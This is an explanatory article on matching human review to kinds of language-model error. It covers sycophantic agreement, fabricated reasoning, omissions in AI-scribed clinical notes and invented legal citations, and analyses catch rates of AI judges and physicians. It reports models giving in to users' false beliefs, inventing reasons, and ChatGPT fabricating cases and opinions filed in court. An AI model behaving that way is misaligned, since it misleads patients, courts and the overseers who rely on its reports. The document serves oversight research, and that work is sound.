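# Matching the kind of human oversight to the kind of model error

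## Kinds of model error, kinds of oversight and how review is measured

Human oversight of AI means, roughly, that people watch what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. Hospitals, law firms, schools and software companies rely on it because the systems that now draft much of their text still make mistakes. Most of those systems are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of writing and produce writing in reply. A model can write down the wrong dose, give a reason that nobody ever had, leave out an important finding, or go along with a user who is mistaken. It is an open question whether one kind of review can catch all of these errors, or whether each needs its own reviewers, checks and rule for passing work to a person. Reviewers have limited time, and a check that works well on wrong doses may be useless on missing findings.

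### Four errors in one summary

In an invented example, a 78-year-old woman has spent six days in hospital with pneumonia. Her record lists apixaban, a blood thinner, at 2.5 mg twice a day. Her doctors switched antibiotics on the second day because she developed a rash. A scan showed a small nodule in her lung, and the radiologist wanted another scan in three months. She arrived confused, with low sodium, and her confusion cleared once her sodium rose. A doctor who has just come on shift asks a language model to summarise the stay.

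A *detail error* is a specific wrong item in an output, such as a dose, a sign, a date or a line of code. If the summary wrongly gives the apixaban dose as 5 mg, anyone with the medication chart can catch the error by looking up one number, without knowing why the patient takes the drug. Small errors can still cause harm. The trade publication EHRIntelligence reported an example from a 2024 article by Goodman and colleagues, in which a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a cough and a model's summary added the word "fever". That one word could tip a doctor towards diagnosing pneumonia.

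Now suppose every item is right, but the summary attributes the change of antibiotic to a laboratory result showing resistant bacteria, and there was no such result. This is *fabricated reasoning*, in which the stated reasons are invalid, invented or not the ones that produced the answer. Checking the drug chart won't reveal this error, because the drug and the date both match. A reviewer has to look for the event behind the reason, by checking whether there is a culture result and whether it came before the switch. If the error is missed, a later doctor who believes the bacteria were resistant will not know about the rash and may prescribe the same drug again.

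Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, came across a case of this kind when general practitioners rated summaries of 70 simulated patient records. One summary explained a higher dose of a diabetes drug by "worsening control". In the full record the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and the blood test that could have shown worsening control had not yet taken place. (GPT-4 wrote those summaries in the winter of 2023–24, so the case illustrates the error and is no guide to how often current models make it.)

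A *confident omission* is the absence of something that matters from an output that reads as complete. If a summary leaves out a patient's lung nodule, for example, every sentence in it can still be true. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) explains that omissions are harder to find than invented statements because there is no fixed set of claims to verify. The reviewer has to go through the whole chart, decide which facts matter, and then check whether the summary covers them. Competent people can disagree about which facts matter. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a summary that correctly reported a patient's move from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished the nine-day course of treatment and that the tablets were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. One physician thought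 the omission was likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers saw no risk in it.

Finally, in *sycophantic agreement* the model endorses what the user believes or wants when the evidence does not support it. Suppose the doctor's request began with the words "this lady with dementia" and the summary opened with "known dementia", although nobody had diagnosed it. A reader with the list of diagnoses might well strike out the phrase like any other wrong detail, but that would correct only one summary. If the request's wording caused the error, keeping opinions out of requests could protect every summary. A reviewer cannot identify the cause from the summary alone, and needs to compare it with what the model writes when the user has voiced no belief.

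Researchers make that comparison in more than one way. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) had nine models play a doctor talking to a simulated patient. In some runs the patient pressed a diagnosis, which could be anything from the correct one to a made-up disease, and in control runs the patient held no belief about the diagnosis. In one run, Gemma-3-27B ranked the right diagnosis first, then dropped it within a single turn for an invented "Vorliera syndrome". *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) compared answers to medical questions before and after the user made a false claim. It kept only the trials in which the model's first answer was correct, so ignorance is a poor explanation for a later switch. When the false claim came in the opening message, the study could only count wrong answers that matched the claim, and the model might have got some of those wrong anyway.

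In *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record*, Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent in a working hospital read real patients' notes and judge whether doctors had good grounds for ordering blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood. When the agent was told that this was the question, it consistently agreed with the doctors. A second agent, warned that the first might be prone to error, overruled it in nearly every case. Neither agent's judgments can have depended much on the patients' condition. The researchers then removed the cue and asked only whether the patient met listed criteria for an unnamed test, but the agents still tended to agree with the care team's decision.

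### Who reviews, with what check, and which outputs

A fuller definition of oversight comes from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany. The paper defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" that come with using an AI system for a given task. One or more people monitor the system and its outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds when it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a person who signs off on every output without preventing any harm is not providing effective oversight, even if they are formally responsible for it.

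Anyone who sets up this kind of oversight has to make three choices, which are easy to confuse. One is who reviews. Gaube and colleagues' examples are an operator who watches single outputs, a domain expert who takes the borderline cases, developers who study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer. The reviewer can also be an *AI judge*, a model that assesses another model's output. The choice of reviewer affects which errors are visible at all. For example, a developer who compares thousands of summaries could notice that a model shifts its summaries to match whatever doctors write in their requests, which no single summary would reveal.

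Another choice is the *check*, a defined test that a person or a machine applies to an output. Examples include looking up a dose, reading the whole record for what the summary lacks, and running the request again without the user's opinion in it. Even a good reviewer will miss the error if the check is wrong for it. Gaube and colleagues say that successful monitoring requires the relevant information to be available and the overseer to notice it and interpret it correctly. An expert radiologist who sees only the summary doesn't have the relevant information, because nothing in the summary points to the missing nodule. With the invented laboratory result, the reviewer is more likely to fail at interpretation, because the sentence is visible but sounds medically plausible.

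An *escalation rule* determines which outputs go to a human reviewer, or to a second or more expert one. It may send everything, a random sample, or whatever a machine has flagged. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who oversaw a chatbot for 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week, after the fact. Faas and colleagues argue that requiring a person to approve every answer before it goes out makes that person a gate in the process, and that a gate which people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all".

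Routine approval is related to *automation bias*, the well-studied tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less scrutiny than it deserves. Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to stay aware of this tendency, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, uses "omission error" and "commission error" for lapses by the human operator. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), medical students prescribed drugs with the help of alerts. An omission error was a student's failure to detect a genuine prescribing mistake, and a commission error was withholding a safe drug because of a false alert. A doctor who trusts an AI summary and overlooks the wrong apixaban dose commits an "omission error" in this sense, even though nothing is missing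 from the summary. When the terms describe the output instead, an omission is missing content, and an *error of commission* is an error present in the text, such as added or altered content.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people supervise AI work they could not reliably assess unaided. For example, a second model might argue against the first, or break a long answer into pieces that a person can judge. The need for these methods grows as models improve, partly because good models present their own difficulties for supervisors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) stresses how hard it is to give useful help to people judging a system they know is usually, but not always, right.

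### Catch rates and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer does. The *catch rate* is the share of real errors of a given kind that a reviewer or check flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of error-free outputs that the same reviewer or check flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries contain an error. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% finds 30 and misses 20. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the reviewer also flags 95 of the 950 sound summaries. Only 30 of the 125 flags, or 24%, point to a real error. That share is low mostly because errors are rare, though whoever follows up the flags will think the reviewer careless. If 500 of the 1,000 summaries contained an error, the same reviewer would raise 350 flags and be right about 300 of them.

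A high catch rate on its own is worth nothing, since a reviewer who flags every summary scores 100%. Signal detection theory, which began with problems such as picking out a faint radar echo from noise, offers a way to tell skill from mere readiness to flag. On this account each summary leaves the reviewer with some strength of suspicion, faulty summaries produce more suspicion on average than sound ones, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI. They separate *sensitivity*, how well someone can detect errors, from *response bias*, how readily that person reports one on given evidence. (Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the plain catch rate, which is a different thing.)

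The standard measure of sensitivity is d′, pronounced "dee-prime". It is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty and for sound outputs, in units of their spread:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. The reviewer who catches 60% of errors and flags 10% of sound summaries has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. A colleague who catches 84% of errors but flags 30% of sound summaries also has a d′ of about 1.5. The colleague finds 42 errors instead of 30 but raises 190 more false alarms, and the first reviewer could match that result by lowering the threshold for flagging a summary. A reviewer who catches 84% of errors and flags only 10% of sound summaries has a d′ of about 2.3, and is better at distinguishing flawed summaries from sound ones.

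The blood-culture audit shows the effect of moving a threshold. The signal was an appropriate order, and the agents read every note from a patient's stay up to that order. When one favourable note was enough, they passed 77% of the appropriate orders and 64% of the inappropriate ones. When a tenth of the notes had to be favourable, they passed 71% and 50%. When a majority had to be favourable, they passed 3% of the inappropriate orders and none of the appropriate ones. The exact figures matter little, because Rodriguez-Nava and colleagues tested 67 orders with small models that newer ones have since overtaken. But no threshold could make up for the agents' poor ability to distinguish appropriate orders from inappropriate ones.

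Someone has to decide what qualifies as an error before anyone can count the errors that reviewers catch. Langer and colleagues make this point about unfair outputs, where the overseer must first choose a standard of fairness. Omissions seem to raise the same problem, judging by the disagreement over the antibiotics summary. A catch rate is also hard to measure because it is a share of all the errors, including those that nobody noticed. Researchers often address this with a *planted-error study*, in which they put known errors into outputs and measure how many the reviewers find. These studies are somewhat artificial, because a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than one a model makes by itself.

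### Reviewing without knowing which error is there

Matching reviewers to errors is hard because nobody knows what kind of error an output contains before checking it. Human work at least offers some hints. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that people tend to err at the edges of their knowledge, make several related mistakes at once, and often admit that they do not know. They argue that language models err at seemingly random points across subjects and sound just as confident when they are wrong. This probably overstates the randomness, but reviewers cannot rely on the tone of a summary to tell them whether it contains errors.

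One solution is to layer checks, so that every output passes through several. The other is to route each output to a particular check, using features of the task that are visible in advance and predict the likely error. An invented example shows what each approach can achieve. Among 1,000 outputs, 60 contain one detail error each and another 40 contain one omission each. Reviewer A catches 80% of detail errors and 20% of omissions, while Reviewer B catches 20% of detail errors and 80% of omissions.

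| Arrangement | Detail errors found (of 60) | Omissions found (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| B alone | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| A and B, catches overlap as far as possible | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| A and B, misses independent | 50.4 | 33.6 | 84 |
| Two reviewers like A, misses independent | 57.6 | 14.4 | 72 |

The figure of 84 assumes that A and B err independently. A misses 20% of detail errors and B misses 80%, so both miss 16%, and the same holds for omissions. The figure of 80 is the worst case, in which A has already found every detail error that B finds, and B every omission that A finds. Even then, the pair finds more than the 72 found by two independent reviewers like A, because B catches different errors, although B alone is the weaker reviewer. Two reviewers of the same kind may find fewer than 72, because they may have a *shared blind spot*, an error that both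 miss for the same reason. If a second A misses exactly what the first one misses, the total stays at 56.

Layering takes twice the labour and produces more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of the 900 sound outputs, independently of the other, the pair flag 19%, or 171, compared with 90 for one reviewer. Routing needs only one review per output, and it would find 80 errors if it always sent detail errors to A and omissions to B. If it picks the right reviewer with the same probability p for both kinds of error, it finds 20 + 60p errors, which exceeds the 56 that A finds alone only when p is above 60%.

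All of this assumes that reviewers differ sharply in what they catch, but human reviewers may not. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions and objective errors at roughly the same rate, a quarter to a third of each. If that holds widely, a second physician provides another review but little specialisation. A reviewer who resembles A or B is then more likely to be a machine, or a person given a different check.

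Routing needs features that predict errors. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied 100 emergency visits and found signs that an error's location in a summary depends on its type. Inaccuracies and invented statements appeared most often in the section on the plan of care. A hospital could have one reviewer check that section against the chart and another read the original notes for information missing from the rest of the summary. The wording of a request can also help predict errors. When a doctor writes "this lady with dementia", the model may repeat the doctor's belief. Software could flag such requests, or rerun them without the phrase, before anyone reads the answer.

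## Finding what AI-written clinical notes leave out

Clinical notes are a good test of whether omissions need a separate check, because a transcript of the consultation can show what a note ought to contain. Many clinics now use an *AI scribe*, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. A language model usually writes the draft in sections, such as illness history and treatment plan. The clinician chooses which sections to put into the patient's record, edits them and signs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *One note in three* that in Great Britain a scribe that summarises consultations does not count as a medical device, and that this ruling depends on the clinician's review.

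In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues compared an AI scribe's drafts with the finished notes from 200 consultations where the clinician had made edits. They counted 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements, mostly involving clinical facts such as test orders, symptoms and drugs. Some of the inserted facts may never have been said aloud, in which case the scribe could not have recorded them. The comparison also cannot reveal facts that both the scribe and the clinician missed.

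### How often scribes leave things out

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians at a Californian health system to rate 356 AI-written drafts of their own notes during a pilot in 2024. The physicians found that 18% of the drafts left out something they would have included and 11.5% contained invented information. Most of the 64 omissions were minor, but physicians rated seven as a serious risk if left uncorrected. In one of the worst, the draft did not mention a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. Of 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, 15% went into the record unchanged.

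Other audits report omissions as a share of all errors, and the shares are high. Fox and colleagues collect figures of 54% and 83% for two products in one audit, 76% across five products in another, and 86% for notes that ChatGPT-4 wrote from transcripts. This is probably partly because a note condenses a long conversation, which gives a model many more chances to drop a fact than to invent one. Some auditors also score notes against a list of key elements from the consultation, so they count every listed element that is missing.

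Fox and colleagues found that omissions made up a much smaller share of the errors they counted. They ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. A model proposed thousands of possible errors, then two models from different companies tried to refute each one, and a third decided when they disagreed. Of the 618 errors that remained, 23% were omissions. In one omission, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status.

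The low share mostly reflects how the reviewers worked. They accepted 24.6% of the candidates for invented content but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions. An invented fact can be checked against the transcript, but a missing fact is an error only if it belonged in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the reviewers had dismissed 17 as immaterial and 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The standard of review also has a large effect, since one model accepted 9.3% of 1,295 candidate errors when instructed to refute them and 79% of the same set under lenient instructions.

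Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes. Like Taylor and colleagues' 18%, this figure counts notes rather than errors. The two studies' methods differ so much that the agreement could be luck, but both suggest that roughly one note in six lacks something its reviewers thought it should have.

### Notes with one known error

The same team then tested whether an AI judge can find such omissions, in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. The researchers have a commercial interest in the answer, because they work for Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, and they recommend a method they designed. They have released the test notes, the prompts and the judges' verdicts on those notes, so outsiders can check most of the work.

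To measure a catch rate for omissions, the team needed notes that lacked one particular fact but were otherwise complete. Notes by human clinicians were a poor starting point. When the team compared 98 of them with transcripts of the same consultations, every note had at least one material discrepancy. The averages were about 11 per note in a British collection and 7 in an American one.

So the team built its own notes. A model read each transcript and listed the facts that a complete note should record, with a supporting quotation for each. Three more model calls criticised the list. A model then used the list to repair the clinician's note, and the repaired version became the "clean twin". On consultations that the researchers had written themselves, the listing step found 646 of the 650 facts that they had listed, so it seems to miss little.

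Removing a fact was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the clinical note. For the newest pairs, the team found every statement of a fact and deleted the ones it wanted to remove. Two models from different families then checked that the fact was absent, that the other facts had survived, and that the note still read naturally. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, only 71 passed, and the team discarded the rest.

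The finished collection has 500 pairs of notes. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it has an error of commission. The main tests used 495 of the pairs.

Eight judge designs then read the notes, all running on the same GPT-family model. They combined three choices:

- The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note lacked anything important.
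- It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- It gave one answer, or the team combined eight.

For each pair, the team recorded whether the judge scored the flawed note below the clean version. A tie earned half a point, so a judge that guessed would average 0.50. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on errors of commission, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

Even those figures overstate how well the judges would do in a clinic, which has only the note and no clean version to compare it with. The simplest judge, which checked only whether the note's content was supported and gave a single yes-or-no answer, flagged 84% of the notes with an error of commission, 9.6% of those with an omission and 8.9% of the clean ones. Its flags therefore carried almost no information about omissions. A judge also told to look for missing facts flagged 40% of the notes with an omission,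 but it flagged 32% of the clean ones too. That is a d′ of about 0.2, compared with roughly 2.3 for the simplest judge on errors of commission.

One weakness in this comparison is that all the errors of commission came from an earlier round of construction, while most of the omissions were new. When the team left out the older omissions, the gap grew slightly. The choice of model matters more. A plain judge from the Gemini family, with instructions to check for missing facts, scored 0.96 on errors of commission and 0.68 on omissions. It caught about 20% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2%, which no GPT-family design managed. The team could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, so the improvement could come from the model itself or from the extra reasoning.

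### Why a missing fact is hard to see

When a clinical note omits something, a judge has no text in the note to start from. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) studied this problem outside medicine in *AbsenceBench*. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave models both the original and the shortened copy, and asked which lines were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, scored 69.6% on a measure that penalises both missed deletions and false reports. When the researchers instead inserted stray lines into the poems, three models identified them almost perfectly.

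The researchers' explanation is that language models relate pieces of text through a mechanism called *attention*, which matches against a "key" carried by each piece, and a deleted line has no key. To test this, Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever a line was missing, and scores rose by an average of 35.7%. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows where the missing line was. The scores come from early-2025 models and don't show what current models can do.

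The gap does not seem to disappear as models grow. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that, in lists of acceptable answers, wrongly inserted items were six to seven times easier to detect than missing ones. In one family of models, scores for judging given items rose from 0.60 to 0.77 between the smallest and largest versions, while scores for producing the full list rose from 0.26 to 0.48. A reviewer who has to certify that nothing is missing needs to be able to produce the full list, and the same presumably goes for a lawyer checking a brief for missing precedents.

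A judge of clinical notes has a harder task than Fu's models, because most of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in the note. Also, no one can mark the gaps in advance without already knowing where they are. The Composo team tried easier remedies first. Its own commercial judge had an instruction that read "Omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line made the judge slightly worse at ordering the omission pairs (its score fell from 0.518 to 0.505), and replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the score only to 0.556. Combining eight answers instead of using one added about 0.04 on average.

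The team also used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt, rewrites it using a log of its mistakes, and keeps the versions that do better. GEPA's rewrite of the best ordinary judge's prompt looked promising on the consultations it used for selection. On 47 consultations GEPA had not used, the gain was 0.004, far less than the variation between runs.

That failure is weaker evidence against prompting than it first appears. In an early search, GEPA had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. But the team had switched off the model's reasoning and limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, so it had no room to follow the instruction. With a larger token budget, the same prompt became one of the two methods that worked.

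### Listing the facts, then checking each one

Both methods replace the question "is anything missing?" with a series of narrower ones. For the invented pneumonia patient in the previous section, a judge would have to answer "does the summary mention the lung nodule?", which gives it something definite to search for. The first method is a pipeline of separate steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the clinically important facts. It finds about 39 on average. A model that had read the note might be drawn towards the facts already there.
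2. A second model strikes out duplicates and anything the transcript does not support. It grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A judge takes the list to the note and decides whether the note records each fact fully, partly or not at all. A further pass takes a second look at the facts that seem absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

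The last step, flagging any absent critical fact, caught 20.6% of omissions in the notes the team had held back for testing. Flagging notes that covered a low share of the facts caught 7.6%, from the same verdicts and with the same false-alarm rate. One missing fact in 38 lowers coverage by less than three percentage points. Clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission 92.9%, so no cut-off could separate them well.

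Giving an ordinary judge the list of facts raised its result on omission pairs only from 0.57 to 0.63 when it still gave one overall score. Having it give a separate verdict on each fact raised the result to 0.79.

The second method uses GEPA's prompt and lets the model reason. In a single call, the model lists the facts, checks them and returns a score out of 10. The team ran it three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two scores were below 10.

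| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, all omissions | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Catch rate, critical omissions | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| True flags in 1,000 notes, 100 with an omission | 25 | 37 |
| False flags in the same 1,000 notes | 24 | 56 |
| What a flag contains | the missing fact and its grade | a score below 10 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

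In 1,000 notes, the single prompt finds 12 more omissions than the pipeline and raises 32 more false alarms. Both methods have a d′ of about 1.2, which suggests that they are about equally good at telling notes with omissions from clean ones and differ mainly in how readily they flag a note. This estimate is rough because it rests on three false alarms from the pipeline and seven from the single prompt among 112 clean notes. The choice between them probably depends on who follows up the flags. With a pipeline flag, a clinician might only need to check whether the note records an allergy to clindamycin, which takes seconds. With a low score from the single prompt, the clinician has to reread the whole note against the transcript. Of the 100 omissions, the pipeline misses 75 and the single prompt misses 63.

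The pipeline finds omissions in much the same way the team created them, by listing facts from a transcript, so it may simply be well suited to this benchmark. The researchers reply that a cruder fact-listing method, with separately written prompts, did about as well on the same pairs. This reduces the concern, but the same team built both methods, and no outside clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions would count as failures in practice.

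Notes from the commercial scribes are a better test. The team took 87 notes from its census that had a confirmed omission and 174 in which it had found nothing wrong. The pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with an omission and 22% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of those false alarms may be real omissions that the team missed, because few real notes are complete. But a clinic could not use either method at these settings. After the team reset its threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The best ordinary judge, at its original threshold, caught 29.9% at a false-alarm rate of 9.8%. The single prompt still did better, but by much less than on the benchmark.

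A stronger model also narrows the difference. With Gemini, the pipeline caught 22.1% of omissions in the held-out notes, while an ordinary Gemini judge caught 16.5% at the same false-alarm rate. Listing the facts still helped, and the pipeline's flags were more useful because they named what was missing. But a clinic with a good enough model might reasonably decide the extra steps are not worth the money.

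### What the new checks miss

The pipeline is worse at catching errors of commission. Its coverage score ordered those pairs correctly only 66% of the time, against 94% for the best ordinary judge, because a note can include an invented allergy and still contain every fact on the list, which leaves its coverage unchanged. A clinic that relied on the pipeline would need a second judge to check that the transcript supports the note. *CARE* (2026), a system for checking medical summaries, separates these checks. One component flags possible omissions, another flags sentences that may be invented, and a human reader makes the decision.

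The division is not strictly necessary, since the single prompt scored 0.98 on errors of commission and also caught more omissions than the pipeline did at its chosen threshold. But the single prompt scored only 0.67 at ordering the omission pairs, compared with 0.80 for the pipeline. The evidence from machines therefore supports a different procedure for omissions, but one reviewer can carry it out alongside the usual check.

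Both methods fail when the note states the missing fact somewhere else. In one test note, the examination section omitted an important finding, but the doctor's impression further down still referred to it. The benchmark's main test set has 57 such omissions. The pipeline caught none of them, and the single prompt caught four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce by chance.

Whether these are failures is debatable, since a reader who goes through the whole note can often find the fact. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that in 55 of 61 such pairs the remaining mention is under a different heading, so a doctor who looks only at the section where the fact belongs will not see it. The paper proposes checking each section separately, but the team has not tried that yet.

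### What physicians catch

If people, like AI judges, miss omissions more often than other errors, clinics should organise human review around omissions too. The Composo team did not test human reviewers, but an appendix to its paper collects the published figures on them. The most relevant come from the planted-error study by Biro and colleagues, described earlier, in which physicians caught omissions and objective errors at similarly low rates.

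The other studies in the appendix set easier or different tasks. Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. The appendix cites this figure from the *CARE* paper as an optimistic upper bound. Twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of missing words in reports, with individual rates from 42% to 92%, but the surrounding sentence could reveal the gap. Two physicians judged whether clinical texts contained an error and were right 81% and 69% of the time, but that benchmark included only wrong statements, not omissions. None of these figures covers facts that a note states elsewhere.

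The planted-error study weakens the case for matching human reviewers to kinds of error, but matching the kind of check to the error may still help. According to the team, the physicians worked without the source document, which would have made both kinds of error hard to confirm. Their similar catch rates may partly reflect this. The higher figure for clinicians who had the source is consistent with this explanation, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. A physician with a list of facts to look up might do better still, but the Composo team did not test that. Group averages can also hide individuals who are good at catching one kind of error and bad at catching the other.

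Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, came closer to watching physicians at work. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases, generated from written records rather than recorded speech. An audit of the drafts found one invented procedure, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. A single error is too little evidence to conclude much about experience, especially as the physicians had already worked through each case once.

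The same audit found six omissions. Song and colleagues do not report whether the physicians restored the missing facts, but they did look for them in notes the physicians had written by hand. Those notes left out the same fact in 21 of 36 instances. The researchers conclude that the facts were probably unimportant, but the physicians may instead have overlooked them, as the model did. A physician who leaves something out when writing from scratch seems unlikely to notice that a draft lacks it.

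Editing did not make the drafts more complete overall. Three other physicians, who didn't know which version they were reading, rated the edited notes 4.23 out of 5 for completeness and the unedited drafts 4.34. They rated the edited notes higher for conciseness. The physicians who edited the drafts seem to have trimmed them and may have cut a little useful content.

### Agreeing which omissions matter

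Any check for omissions depends on a judgement about which facts a note needs, and that judgement is unstable. The Composo team asked two frontier models, successive generations from one company, to grade the importance of 171 details from consultations. The models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.18, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Of 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

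The team then wrote a rubric. Graders check, in order, whether the error could lead a competent doctor to do something different, whether it removes a safety net, and whether it weakens the note as a record. If either of the first two is true, the fact is critical. A grader who is torn between two grades gives the lower one. Using the rubric, two models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.66. Both the models and most of the items had changed since the earlier test, so the two results aren't directly comparable. On a set closer to the original, agreement using the rubric was between 0.50 and 0.56, which is still a large improvement.

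A clinician not otherwise involved in the research used the rubric to grade 12 errors from the census. Nine grades matched the existing ones, and the other three differed by one step. But Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine, and agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (0.24 on a scale similar to kappa).

These disagreements matter in practice because the pipeline's escalation rule depends on which facts are graded "critical". If the pipeline also flags notes that lack a supporting fact, its catch rate rises from 25% to 59%, but it then flags 36% of the clean notes. A physician on the research team regraded ten of the facts that had triggered a flag and, working blind, called only one critical. After reviewing the context, the physician called six critical and considered all ten clinically material. A hospital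 that adopted such a check would have to decide with its own clinicians what a note must never leave out, and then set the threshold using its own notes.

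## Invented, misread and missing authorities in court filings

A legal brief is in one way easier to check than a clinical note. Lawyers support their arguments with *authorities*, mostly earlier court decisions, and give the volume and page where a reader can find each one. The reader can then check whether the decision exists and what the court decided. But if a brief leaves out a decision that the court has to follow, the reader has no citation to look up.

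Citing an invented decision and misreading a real one are both errors of commission. They are also fabricated reasoning, because a citation gives the court a reason to rule a certain way. Leaving out a relevant decision is a confident omission.

The best-known invented authorities come from *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions it had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

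Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represent themselves, but *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

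New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools, though the latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had expected no such improvement. They gave 92 drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models and counted citations that were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell from around 25% in early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The court figures suggest Liu and colleagues were too pessimistic about invented cases. Misread and missing authorities are harder to catch, so a falling count is weaker evidence that those errors have become less common.

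### An order that relied on invented cases

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a lawyer and a judge both failed to catch invented authorities. A man in Georgia had divorced his wife in 2022 after serving her "by publication", which means giving public notice of the lawsuit instead of delivering the papers to her. She had moved to Texas and asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent decisions.

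In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia reviewed a trial court order that cited two invented cases. The husband's lawyer had cited the same cases in an earlier filing and appears to have drafted the order for the judge. The wife's side pointed out the problem on appeal. There was no transcript of the hearing, so the appeal court would normally have presumed that the trial court had followed the law, but the invented cases overturned that presumption. In June 2025 it vacated the order and sent the case back for a new hearing.

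The husband's lawyer had meanwhile filed another brief, in which 11 of the 15 case citations were invented or irrelevant. The court fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum allowed. Watkins suspected that AI had written the brief but made no finding on that.

A similar failure reached the Supreme Court of Georgia a year later in a murder case, *Payne v. State* (2026). A prosecutor admitted using AI to draft briefs and a proposed order without verifying the citations. Nine citations in the trial court's order were invented or did not support the point. The ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* reports that the justices noted the faulty filings at oral argument. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports that the court vacated the order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before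 it for six months.

### Three errors in one brief

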